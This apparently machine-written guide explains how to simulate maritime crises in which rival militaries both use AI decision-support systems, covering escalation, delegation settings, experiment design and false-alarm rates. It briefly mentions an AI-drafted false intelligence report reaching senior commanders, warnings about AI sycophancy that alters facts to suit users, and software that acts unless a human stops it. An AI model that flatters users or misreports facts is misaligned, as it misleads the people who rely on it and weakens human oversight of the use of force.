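# Simulating crises in which opposing militaries both use AI decision-support systems

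## What these simulations represent: crises, wargames and military AI advisers

Armed forces, research institutes and universities simulate international crises to study how a confrontation between two states could turn into a war. Some recent simulations include artificial intelligence (AI) in one or both sides' headquarters, because real headquarters now rely on it. The software labels what cameras and radars detect, drafts intelligence summaries and suggests what a commander might do next. When two rivals both use such software, each side's software responds to behaviour that the other side's software helped to produce. There is no public record of how this affects a serious crisis between major powers, which is why researchers simulate it.

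### Crises, wargames and computer models

A crisis is a confrontation in which the leaders of at least one state see a threat to something they value highly, have limited time to respond, and think fighting is more likely than usual. The political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld used roughly these conditions to catalogue international crises since 1918. A confrontation can meet all three without a shot being fired. Much of a crisis consists of working out what the other side intends, such as whether a ship that left port this morning is heading to an exercise or somewhere else.

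A wargame is a simulated conflict or crisis in which players receive a briefing, choose a move, see the consequences and choose again, usually over a few hours or days. The players may be officers, officials, students or, in some recent games, language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots).

A computer model without players replaces those choices with rules. Suppose two invented states, Blue and Red, dispute a strait, and Red sends two extra ships. In a wargame, a person playing Blue decides how to respond. In a computer model, a line of code makes Blue add two ships whenever Red adds two. The model can run ten thousand times overnight, and its builder can change one number and see how the results change, but it contains only the decision rules the builder wrote. A wargame includes human judgement, with its surprises and misunderstandings, but a research team may manage only a handful of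 runs because each takes busy people a day.

Adjudication means deciding what follows from the players' moves. Suppose Blue's player orders a frigate to block a Red patrol boat. Adjudication settles whether the boat turns away, whether the hulls touch, and who ashore hears about it and when. An umpire can rule from experience, as Prussian officers did in the freer versions of their nineteenth-century *Kriegsspiel*. Alternatively, a rulebook with dice and tables can set the odds, or software can compute the outcome. Umpires cope well with moves that nobody foresaw, but two of them may rule differently on the same move. Rules and software are consistent, but they also repeat their mistakes. Adjudication can also produce the escalation that the organisers set out to measure. If the umpire decides that the collision drowned six sailors, the players will be angrier in the next round than if it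 only scraped the paint.

### Escalation and its kinds

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. The best-known model of it is the 44-rung ladder that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described in *On Escalation* (1965). The lowest rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which governments hint at trouble. The fifth is a show of force, the eighth is harassing acts of violence, and the twelfth is large conventional war. The highest is "spasm" war, in which each side fires everything it has. Six thresholds divide the rungs into groups, and Kahn expected leaders to hesitate at each threshold.

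The ladder introduces nuclear weapons at the fifteenth rung, so about two-thirds of its rungs are more severe than anything that happens in a typical maritime dispute. Designers of crisis games therefore tend to write their own shorter scales, with finer steps near the bottom. Kahn treated the ladder as a metaphor. States can skip rungs or climb down, and the two sides may disagree about which rung they are on.

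That last possibility is the reason for sorting escalation by intent. The simplest case is deliberate escalation, in which a side raises the stakes on purpose. In April 1988, four days after an Iranian mine nearly sank the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*, the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf and fought the Iranian vessels that came out in response. The United States wanted Iran to see the attack as an escalation.

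Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that takes it does not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals, but it apparently never reached the crew. By one crew member's account, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready a nuclear torpedo. He did not fire it, so this inadvertent escalation stopped just short of nuclear use.

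Accidental escalation comes from an event that nobody with authority intended, such as a malfunction. In July 2016 the crew of a Taiwanese patrol ship launched a supersonic anti-ship missile by mistake during a drill in port. The missile flew towards the Taiwan Strait and hit a Taiwanese fishing boat, killing the skipper. No escalation followed, but it might have if the boat had been Chinese. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, makes the same distinction between accidental and inadvertent escalation, and expects both to become more likely as the United States and China field autonomous weapons without a shared understanding of how those weapons will interact.

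Some events are hard to classify as deliberate or accidental. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet that its crew had mistaken for a Houthi anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew meant to fire, but not at that aircraft. A simulation can count such a case as accidental, but it would be useful to log the misidentification as a separate event, because misidentification can also lead a commander to make a deliberate move that the other side finds inexplicable.

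### What military AI does now

A decision-support system is software that interprets information or recommends actions to a commander, who keeps the formal decision. Battle-management software coordinates sensors, units and weapons, and its owners may allow it to act on its own recommendations. The Maven Smart System, the most visible American example, has features of both. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and the data company Palantir builds it. All the regional commands use it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

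Maven was originally built to interpret sensor data. Drones and satellites record far more than analysts can watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of imagery from the satellites of one company, Maxar. Image-recognition models therefore scan the footage first and put a yellow box around each likely target, and a human analyst is supposed to check the label. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

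Language models made it practical for software to draft assessments. Officials told Terrill that the Maven system handles about 6 million pages of text a day (*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, has a tool that summarises the past 24 hours for its commander in about 15 seconds. The same summary used to take four to five hours of staff time, an official there said in an interview summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). Another tool picks out diplomatic cables relevant to the command's access to bases and airspace.

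Outside Maven, the Pentagon offers commercial chatbots to its whole workforce through GenAI.mil, a platform that had more than 2 million users in one week of September 2026 (Graham, 2026). Most of that use is probably office work. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as the intended uses of the platform's version of ChatGPT. But chatbot-drafted text can move far up the chain of command. In spring 2026, a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship did so, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN.

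The software comes closest to the use of force when it recommends or coordinates action. In Pentagon demonstrations described by CSIS, a Maven user selects a detected target and sees the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, compared by time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Officers used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer gave Harper's conference audience a figure of 13,000 in 38 days. These numbers measure speed and volume. Modelling the system also requires knowing how often its labels are wrong and how often users reject its suggestions. The Pentagon has published neither rate for this campaign.

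American policy is to go further. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued on 9 January sets up seven flagship projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Another project, Ender's Foundry, is to speed up AI-enabled simulation. The memorandum states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", and it calls for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. That pace is a problem for anyone who builds simulations, because a careful model of Blue's adviser may take a year to make, and by then Blue may have replaced the software several times.

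The best open evidence on Chinese systems comes from requests for proposals published by the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, draws on thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024. Its publisher, Georgetown University's CSET, reports that they include requests for decision-support systems that use open sources to inform strategic decisions, and for others that support tactical decisions such as targeting. A further document, cited in Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, is a request for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles with the help of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The same three researchers also found the PLA testing AI for tracking ships and finding targets at sea, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents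 show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A request for proposals shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether anybody delivered it or whether a commander now trusts it.

Chinese military writing leaves unclear how much authority such systems will have. The PLA's newspaper has insisted for years that commanders keep the final decision (Lim, 2026, *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). In June 2026 it warned of a "severe threat" from models that alter facts to suit their users' biases (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). Yet that summer the head of the PLA's army engineering university argued in a leading Chinese defence journal for using AI to automate decisions in real time. Dmytro Syzov (2026), who reported the article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, noted that the programmes themselves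 are top secret.

The American side is only somewhat more open. CSIS had to piece its account together from demonstrations, press reports, a journalist's book and unpublished company documents. It found that Maven's language tools had run on Anthropic's model Claude until a contract dispute led the Pentagon to order its removal, but it could not establish which model would replace it. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk, in *Nukes and AI*, that how each country builds AI into its military is "obviously a well-kept secret". People who simulate these systems therefore know roughly what the systems are used for but very little about how well they perform.

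### How much the software may do

The harm that a wrong output can cause depends on the delegation setting, which determines how much a system may do without human approval. Suppose Blue's software predicts that Red patrol boats are about to surround a Blue supply vessel and recommends moving a frigate closer. Under "advise only", the recommendation appears on a screen, and an officer who agrees writes the order as usual. Under "act after approval", the system prepares the order and sends it once the officer approves. Under "act unless stopped", the system announces the order and sends it after, say, sixty seconds unless somebody cancels it.

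The two settings that allow action differ in what happens when the officer doesn't respond. If the officer is busy, asleep or cut off from the network, the frigate stays where it is under "act after approval" but moves forward under "act unless stopped". One system can also have different settings for different tasks, so that it turns a drone's camera freely but needs approval to move a ship. In Maven's public demonstrations, a person orders each strike. At the other extreme, Sacks imagines a blockade in which unmanned vessels in permanent autonomous mode fire on any foreign craft that comes within a set distance.

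Governments have agreed on very little here. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi recalled that American diplomats took a couple of years to obtain that statement. It does not cover any decision below that level, including all those that a patrol commander in a strait would face.

### Each side can test its own system, but not the pair

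Blue can test its own software thoroughly by replaying recordings of past patrols, staging exercises and asking its own officers to play Red. But it cannot connect its system to Red's and watch what happens, because each side keeps its software secret so that the other cannot learn how to fool it. All of Blue's tests therefore use a stand-in for Red's system, based on Blue's guess about how it works.

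The guess matters more because Red's conduct in a crisis depends on Blue's. Sacks points out that owners can trust an autonomous weapon only within the range of data and scenarios in which they tested it, and real combat often falls outside that range. Two AI-advised sides can push each other's systems outside it. Suppose Blue moves a ship on its system's advice. Red's system classifies the movement as a build-up, and Red's commander sends up more aircraft than usual. Blue's system now receives data unlike any in its test recordings and bases its next recommendation on them. Each output may be reasonable given its input, but no tester on either side has seen the sequence, just as no trading firm had rehearsed the stock-market flash crash of 2010.

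Sacks's blockade is most stable when the unmanned vessels will reliably do what the defender programmed them to do and the approaching side has understood this. Trials at home can go some way towards establishing reliability, but they cannot establish how the approaching side will read the warning, still less how software advising that side will classify it.

A simulation works around the secrecy by inventing both systems and having them interact. Its Red system is still a guess, but an explicit one that the builder can vary, for example by making it cautious, prone to overreact, or likely to mistake fishing boats for warships. If the crisis gets out of control only when Red is most prone to overreact, Blue most needs to find out whether its rival's real system behaves that way. If it gets out of control with nearly every version of Red, the cause is probably Blue's own settings, which Blue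 can change.

### Why the setting is usually a contested sea

Designers often set these games in disputed waters, mainly because actions there are so ambiguous. A fishing boat may be fishing, or its crew may belong to a maritime militia, made up of civilians whom a state organises and pays to press its claims. Coast guard ships ram other vessels and use water cannon, which puts pressure on a rival without the open use of naval guns. Vessels switch off their tracking transponders or broadcast false positions. Patrols from both sides routinely meet at close range with no border fence between them, so a change of course can be ordinary seamanship or a threat. The software therefore has plenty to interpret and many chances to misread it. The possible moves, such as sending a ship, holding it back or following at a distance, are also few enough to write down and easy to reverse.

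Alliances can draw a great power into a maritime dispute it did not start. In the fictional crisis in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a set of games from 2023, a small country called Orange has a maritime dispute with nuclear-armed Purple and a defence treaty with nuclear-armed Green. The scenario clearly resembles the western Pacific. However, because ships are slow, naval games may make people look more in control of their software than they would be in a crisis over missiles or computer networks. A frigate at 25 knots needs four hours to cover 100 nautical miles, which gives a commander time to telephone somebody.

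## Choosing the question, the players and the scenario

### From a broad worry to a testable question

Sponsors often start by asking whether AI causes escalation, which no game can answer because the question doesn't specify which AI, on whose side, with how much freedom to act, or compared with what. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* advises that a team whose sponsor cannot state a problem should work one out with the sponsor before designing the game, and that a game should normally have no more than three or four objectives.

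For the dispute between Blue and Red, a testable question would be whether shots are fired more often when both sides, rather than one, let software act unless stopped. Observers can count shots, and the delegation setting is specific. The natural comparison is the same software under the stricter setting, "act after approval", although a government deciding whether to buy the software at all would compare it with a headquarters that has none. Asking about both sides rather than one focuses the question on the combination of the two systems, which neither side can test on its own.

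Answering it takes four versions of the game. Suppose the two sides play each version many times, and shooting breaks out in these invented percentages of runs:

| | Red's software acts after approval | Red's software acts unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue's software acts after approval** | 5% (neither) | 10% (Red only) |
| **Blue's software acts unless stopped** | 10% (Blue only) | 30% (both) |

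The freer setting on Blue's side alone raises the frequency from 5 to 10 percent, an effect of 5 percentage points. Red's separate effect is also 5 points. If the effects simply added up, the version with both would come out at 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 percent. The actual figure is 30, and the extra 15 points are the interaction, meaning the part of the escalation that appears only when both sides use the setting. As a formula:

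interaction = both − Blue only − Red only + neither = 30 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 15 points

The calculation needs all four numbers. A team that plays only "neither" and "both" will find a rise of 25 points, but it cannot tell whether the two systems escalate in response to each other or whether Red's is quick to escalate against any opponent. Omitting just the "Red only" condition leaves the same ambiguity, since Red's software alone might account for the whole step from 10 to 30 percent.

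A team could also reasonably multiply the effects instead of adding them. Each side's setting doubles the frequency, so multiplying would predict 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 percent. The result of 30 percent exceeds both predictions. If the result had been 20 percent, a team would have reported an interaction only if it added the effects, so the team should choose its rule before it plays. An interaction can also be negative. A result of 8 percent would mean that the two systems together are safer than their separate effects suggest. With few runs, any of these gaps could be due to chance.

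*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) comes close to this design. In its software, Snow Globe, language models played the leaders of two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, which both wanted the same province. The researchers told each leader either to avoid war at all costs (a dove) or to pursue the national goal even if that required a war (a hawk). Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 when only Crimsonia's leader was a hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks.

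That looks like a strong interaction, but Hogan and Brennen did not run the version in which only Azuristan has a hawk. If conflict had also occurred in 20 percent of those runs, adding the two effects would predict 35 percent for two hawks, half of the 70 percent they observed. If it had occurred in 55 percent, there would be no interaction. We can't assume that the two hawks have the same effect, because the goal of Azuristan's is to preserve its country's sovereignty, while the goal of Crimsonia's is to unify the Crimsonian people. Hogan and Brennen also caution against putting much trust in the raw probabilities.

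### Teaching, exploring or testing

Counting outcomes across versions makes sense only in an analytic wargame, which designers build like an experiment and play repeatedly to test a hypothesis. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* distinguishes analytic games from exploratory games, which examine a new problem, and from games that educate and train.

These purposes conflict. In a teaching game, the organisers may make Blue's software mistake a fishing fleet for warships in the second round to teach players to notice such errors, but the number of crises that end in shooting then reflects the lesson plan. The American wargamer Francis McHugh advised designers in 1966 to pick one primary purpose, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* repeats the advice.

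An exploratory game can be worth playing even once, because a single run can make a disaster plausible, though it can't show how likely that disaster is. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) credits it with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that leaders can control nuclear escalation.

To study AI in crises, Rautenbach recommends experimental games with simple rules. Researchers would vary one thing, such as whether players have AI advice, and run the game dozens or even hundreds more times than is traditional. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) shows that games on that scale are possible. It used a cyber-nuclear game with 580 players to examine three hypotheses about how new technologies affect nuclear stability.

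The British and NATO handbooks both warn that wargames cannot be reproduced, because players choose differently each time, and advise against relying on a game alone for numbers. This is a good reason not to read 30 percent as the chance of shooting in a real strait, but it is a weaker objection to comparing the versions. If the team assigns players to the four versions at random, cautious and reckless people will tend to spread evenly across them, so a large enough difference between versions is hard to attribute to who happened to play. A sensible programme would still begin with a few exploratory games, because a team that starts with the experiment may spend its whole budget varying something that hardly matters.

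### One side, two sides, or one and a half

In a one-sided game, the players form a single headquarters and respond to events that the organisers supply. In a two-sided game, opposing teams each pursue their own aims. In a 1.5-sided game, one side plays freely against an opponent that, unknown to the players, follows a script.

Because Red's moves are scripted, every group of Blue players faces the same moves in the same order. If groups with different briefings behave differently, the briefing is the likely reason. This suited CSIS's 1.5-sided games of 2023, which randomly varied what players knew about a rival's AI.

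A scripted opponent cannot show how the two sides' AI systems interact. Suppose the script has Red send up aircraft on the third turn. Those aircraft take off whether Blue's software moved a frigate forward on the second turn or kept it in port. Only Blue reacts to its opponent, so the effects of Blue's software cannot feed back to it through Red's.

A branching script allows some reaction, such as Red sending extra aircraft if the frigate advances. But it contains only the reactions its writer thought of, and a writer who expects the two AI systems to provoke each other will write a script in which they do. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes a related bias, in which organisers choose a weak adversary so that the friendly side looks good.

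Two-sided games cost more and vary more, but they have what the American naval officer William McCarty Little called "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". The separate rooms matter because the software has nothing to misread if Blue and Red look at one shared map. During the Second World War, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit had players who commanded convoy escorts view the game through a restrictive screen, and hid the U-boats' tracks from them. A crisis game needs to restrict both sides in this way, giving each team and its software only what that team's own sensors would pick up.

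### People, language models, or people with AI advisers

Experienced officers and officials bring habits that no designer would think to write down. But running each of the four versions twenty times would take eighty days, and organizers would have to fill two teams each day.

Language models can play eighty games overnight, but they may not play as people would. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) tested this by comparing more than 100 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional US-China crisis. NATO Allied Command Transformation classes a game without people as simulation-assisted analysis rather than a wargame.

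Using a language model to play Blue's commander also has a drawback specific to the question about Blue and Red. The model fills the roles of both adviser and commander, so there is no separate person to overrule a recommendation, approve it without reading it or miss the deadline for cancelling it. Changing the delegation setting therefore has very little effect.

The closest match to a real headquarters is therefore a person with an AI adviser on each side. Snow Globe already lets a human player lead a team whose other members are language models, each with its own viewpoint. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), published by the CIA, recommends AI-enabled games as a safe place for intelligence officers to practise working with AI. Players in experiments also need training before the runs that count, because someone new to the software may ignore or obey it for reasons that would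 disappear after a month of use.

### Moves, turns and the clock

Players can either describe any move they like or choose from a menu. Hogan and Brennen note that earlier games with language models mostly used menus, with 7 types of move in one case and 27 in another. A menu makes runs easy to compare and count, but it can also bias the result. If it offers eight ways to apply pressure and two ways to ease it, a player who picks almost at random will usually escalate. Players also can't make a move the designer left out, such as telephoning the other side's admiral.

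Free moves avoid that problem but are harder to adjudicate. In Snow Globe, a language model combines both sides' plans into a story of what happened. It sometimes repeated itself or made up plans that the players had never stated. Adding "Include unexpected consequences" to its instructions could produce plausible outside events. Such events make the game livelier, but in an experiment they could hide the effect of the software. One compromise is to let players write freely and have observers rate each move on a fixed scale afterwards, without knowing which version they are reading.

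The UK Ministry of Defence points out that the order of play can favour one side. If Blue always moves first, Red always decides with more recent information, and Blue may look like the aggressor only because it moved first. Switching the first mover between runs evens this out. In simultaneous play, which Hogan and Brennen used, each side commits to a plan without seeing the other's. This suits scenarios in which ships move at the same time. It also allows Blue to pull back just as Red advances in response to Blue's previous move, a mismatch that alternating turns tend to hide.

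Designers also choose how much crisis time a turn covers and how long players get to think. Hogan and Brennen's hawks and doves made a single move covering a year. NATO Allied Command Transformation allows turns to take from a few minutes to several days of play, and warns against scheduling too many because players need time to think.

When a game compares delegation settings, its time scale can determine the result. If a turn covers a day and the officer has half an hour to consider it, he will answer every recommendation, and "act unless stopped" will look just like "act after approval". A human officer's sixty-second window to stop an action has to run in real time, while he has other things to do. If the simulation runs at 10,000 times real time, that window lasts six milliseconds, so a rule has to replace the officer.

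These choices limit what each kind of simulation can establish:

| Question | Suitable form | Can it show an interaction between two systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Can officers learn to spot a wrong label? | One-sided teaching game with staged errors | No |
| What could go wrong that nobody has thought of? | Two-sided exploratory game with free moves and AI advisers | It can produce an example, but not a frequency |
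| Do commanders act differently if they think the rival uses AI? | 1.5-sided analytic game | No, because the script does not react |
| Do two systems cause more shooting than their separate effects predict? | Two-sided analytic game in all four versions, with AI-advised people | Yes, for the systems and staffs in the game |
| How do language models behave in command? | Two-sided game between language models | Yes, but with no human commanders |
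| Under which settings do mutual reactions grow? | Computer model with thousands of runs | Yes, under the builder's rules |

### What armed forces use now

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready* that the US defence department relies overwhelmingly on slow, analogue exercises with preset scenarios, and that the results often go unrecorded or unshared.

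The US Air Force is building a replacement called WarMatrix, which links existing combat simulations, databases and language models through one interface. The U.S. Air Force slide presentation *WarMatrix* says an old-style game takes 12 to 18 months and claims a 70 to 80 percent cut in the time needed to develop games and operational plans. The software was first used operationally in a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* reports that more than 150 participants played more than six 24-hour moves, and that physics-based models informed the adjudication while human judgement remained central to it.

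The slides list Maven among the tools around WarMatrix, so Blue's players might one day use Maven in games as well as in crises. The slides list no counterpart for Red, but the roadmap includes an item called "User vs AI". In November 2025 the Air Force asked companies for AI agents that could imitate an adversary and play against people or one another at up to 10,000 times real time (DefenseScoop's *Air Force aiming to turbocharge wargaming with AI* (2025)).

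Software that plays Red replaces the opposing commander, whereas software that advises Red works in that commander's headquarters, where people may misunderstand or overrule it. *Playing the Adversary* (National Security Institute, 2026) describes a game in which NATO defence attachés faced an off-the-shelf AI system playing Russia in an Arctic crisis. The institute found that the system kept up coherent pressure through economic coercion and deniable operations, but represented leaders' psychology and friction between institutions poorly. Those weaknesses matter a great deal to anyone studying how a Russian headquarters would use an AI adviser.

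NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled wargame, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, in November 2025. Language models ran factions, helped players and applied the rules. When the models played alone, they produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When they played alongside people, they explained the rules well but applied them less well. Their performance improved significantly once staff put the rules into a structured format, which could help anyone planning to automate adjudication. The Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes no decision-support system in either side's headquarters.

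The nearest thing to a plan for such a simulation came from Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis. On 30 November 2026 he said that the service would apply the same AI planning tools to Red as to Blue, and that it was working with the intelligence agencies on how adversaries might use AI (Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Both sides would then be using American software. Two copies of one system may share blind spots that real rivals' systems do not have, or predict each other's moves better than separately built systems could. Niewood acknowledged that an adversary's guardrails might differ.

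A game can also represent a rival's AI without running any AI. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a ground combat game that included robotic vehicles with assumed AI abilities. Players used them as armed scouts and often as bait. One of the researchers, Sean Barnett, later argued in the CDA Institute's *On the Advantages of Incorporating AI Systems into Wargames* that games can help players understand how AI systems might interact with other systems in combat. A designer could represent Red's adviser the same way, with a rule that it treats any group of five Blue vessels as a build-up. Classified games may already do this, but the public accounts of WarMatrix, the Norwegian experiment and the Arctic game do not mention it.

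### The running example: Blue and Red in the strait

Blue and Red both claim a strait and patrol it with ships and aircraft. Fishermen, merchant ships and airliners use it too. About 400 vessels and aircraft pass through each day, and both sides' sensors detect all of them as contacts, which are objects that a person or a machine still has to identify. A new contact appears every 3.6 minutes on average, so an officer could glance at each one but could not investigate them all.

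Each side has one decision-support system. It labels the contacts, estimates what the other side is doing and recommends a posture level, which is the side's military stance on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Posture level | What the side is doing |
|---|---|
| 0 | Routine patrol |
| 2 | Sending extra ships and aircraft |
| 4 | Following the other side's vessels at close range |
| 6 | Blocking them or using water cannon |
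| 8 | Aiming weapons at them |
| 9 | Firing warning shots |
| 10 | Firing on the other side |

The odd levels up to 7 cover cases in between. "Shots fired" means level 10 only. The designers have to settle this before the simulation, because a team that decides afterwards whether warning shots count can choose the result.

Both sides start at level 0. On each side, a human commander advised by the software raises, holds or lowers the posture. The two sides move simultaneously, and each turn covers one day of the crisis. Recommendations arrive during the turn, and the sixty-second window for cancelling them runs in real time. The four versions of the game differ only in which side's software has that setting.

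Blue and Red have equal forces and equally good software, which no real pair of rivals would. This equality lets the designers check the game itself, because "Blue only" and "Red only" should produce about the same amount of shooting, as they do in the invented figures. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the designers should look for a fault in the rules or the briefings before they interpret anything else.

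## Modelling one side's AI system and the people who use it

Each day, Blue's headquarters in the strait assesses 400 contacts and makes one decision, whether to raise, hold or lower its posture. Software does much of the work leading to that decision, and people do the rest. A model of the headquarters has to represent both, because the software's labels and warnings, right or wrong, affect the decision only if people trust them enough to act.

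### From sensor to order

The work has eight linked steps. Each step has settings that the modeller must choose, even if the choice is to ignore them.

| Link | What happens at Blue's headquarters | Settings in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Radar, cameras and transponder receivers detect a vessel | Chance of detection, position error, time between updates |
| Combining data | Software merges reports about the same vessel | Readable sources, delay, chance of duplicates or lost notes |
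| Classifying | Software labels the vessel | Share of hostile contacts caught, share of others wrongly flagged |
| Assessing intent | Software estimates what Red is trying to do | Starting assumption about Red, length of memory |
| Generating options | Software lists possible responses | Objective, available moves, how far ahead it looks |
| Recommending | Software puts one posture level at the top of the screen | Number of options shown, stated confidence, reasons given |
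| Human approval | An officer accepts, changes or rejects the advice | Acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, time available, second check |
| Execution | Ships and aircraft carry out the order | Delay, chance of misunderstanding, time left for a recall |

In the running example both sides' sensors detect everything, so errors can start only at the second link, as they often do in practice. A US missile strike in late February 2026 hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found somebody had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that targeting systems did not exchange data. A model that passes every fact intact from link to link cannot produce this kind of failure. The simplest fix is to give each note some chance of getting lost.

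Information can also arrive late. In the *Gettysburg* shootdown of 2024, a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group gave the first clear warning from outside the ship. He noticed friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as an incoming missile, as Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* recounts. The cruiser fired two missiles within about a minute. A model in which all officers see the same picture at the same time would leave out this delay.

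How much past data the software stores affects its assessment of the opponent's intent. Suppose Red is at posture level 4 today. It is backing down if it was at 6 yesterday and building up if it was at 2, but software that stores only today's data will give the same assessment in both cases. The builder must also decide whether to give the software a record of Blue's own moves, because without one, Red's reactions to Blue will look unprovoked.

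The objective influences the options in a similar way. Software that scores each option only by the chance that a Blue supply vessel arrives safely will keep recommending a closer escort. If the score also falls for each posture level Red is likely to add in response, the software may recommend holding the frigate back.

The system tends to lose information about uncertainty as each stage passes its output to the next. The classifier may label some boats "militia" with 60 percent confidence but pass only the label to the intent assessment, and the officer then reads in the recommendation that militia boats are gathering. Errors also accumulate, so if classification, intent and recommendation are each right 90 percent of the time and fail independently, all three are right in about 73 percent of cases. The simulation therefore needs a rule for what confidence figure, if any, the officer sees.

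### How closely to imitate the software

The easiest way to imitate the AI system is with printed cards. An umpire hands Blue's player a card that reads "Five Red vessels, probably militia. Recommend level 4." Writing a set of cards takes an afternoon. Because every player reads the same words, cards are ideal for testing how people respond to advice, but players can't ask them questions, and they don't cover moves that their writer did not foresee.

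Fixed rules in code can respond to the state of the game. For example, they might flag 5 percent of harmless contacts at random and recommend raising the posture by one level whenever the number of flags exceeds a limit. The builder sets every error rate and so knows it exactly.

A language model can read the contact reports, write an assessment and answer the officer's questions. It can also make plausible mistakes that nobody planned, but the builder can't set its error rates directly and has to measure them. A trial on 1,000 harmless contacts with known answers would measure a 5 percent false-alarm rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The trial also needs hostile contacts, and its results apply only to the version of the model and the instructions tested.

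The highest level uses the fielded software itself, with the same screens officers use at work. This software has the real faults, including ones its makers don't know about. Using it requires security clearances, the supplier's cooperation and simulated sensor data in the right format, and the results will probably be classified. It is also available for only one side, since Blue has no access to Red's software.

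| Level | Main cost | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed card | Hours of writing | Testing how people react to fixed advice | Does not adapt |
| Fixed rules | Days or weeks of programming | Varying one setting over thousands of runs | Makes only the errors its builder imagined |
| Language model | Weeks of testing, plus a charge for each run | Written assessments and unexpected errors | Error rates need measuring and may change with the version |
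| Fielded software | Clearances, access and realistic data | Checking one side's actual headquarters | No equivalent for the rival |

A team can use different levels for different parts of the chain. For the question about delegation settings, rules could classify the contacts at known error rates, a language model could write the summary, and a person could approve or reject the recommendation. The team would then know how many false alarms entered the chain and could count how many reached the end.

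### Why most alarms are false

Of the 400 contacts that Blue's software labels each day, 2 are hostile, meaning that Red has sent them to interfere with Blue's vessels. The software catches 95 percent of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. On an average day that produces:

true alarms = 0.95 × 2 = 1.9

false alarms = 0.05 × 398 = 19.9

share of alarms that are real = 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 19.9) = 0.087, or about 9 percent

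An officer who sees an alarm and thinks it is 95 percent likely to be real is therefore overestimating that chance by a factor of more than ten. The software does well on each group of contacts, but the harmless group is 199 times as large, so even a small error rate there produces far more false alarms than real detections. The phrase "95 percent accurate", which a Hoover Institution game used for a fictional system, is not enough on its own to work out how many alarms are real. Even software that never raised an alarm would be right about 398 of the 400 contacts, or 99.5 percent.

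Changing one part of the example at a time shows which settings matter:

| Version | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Hostile contacts missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.9 | 19.9 | 9% | 0.1 |
| Catches every hostile contact | 2.0 | 19.9 | 9% | 0 |
| Stricter: catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.6 | 4.0 | 29% | 0.4 |
| Same software, but 20 contacts are hostile | 19.0 | 19.0 | 50% | 1.0 |

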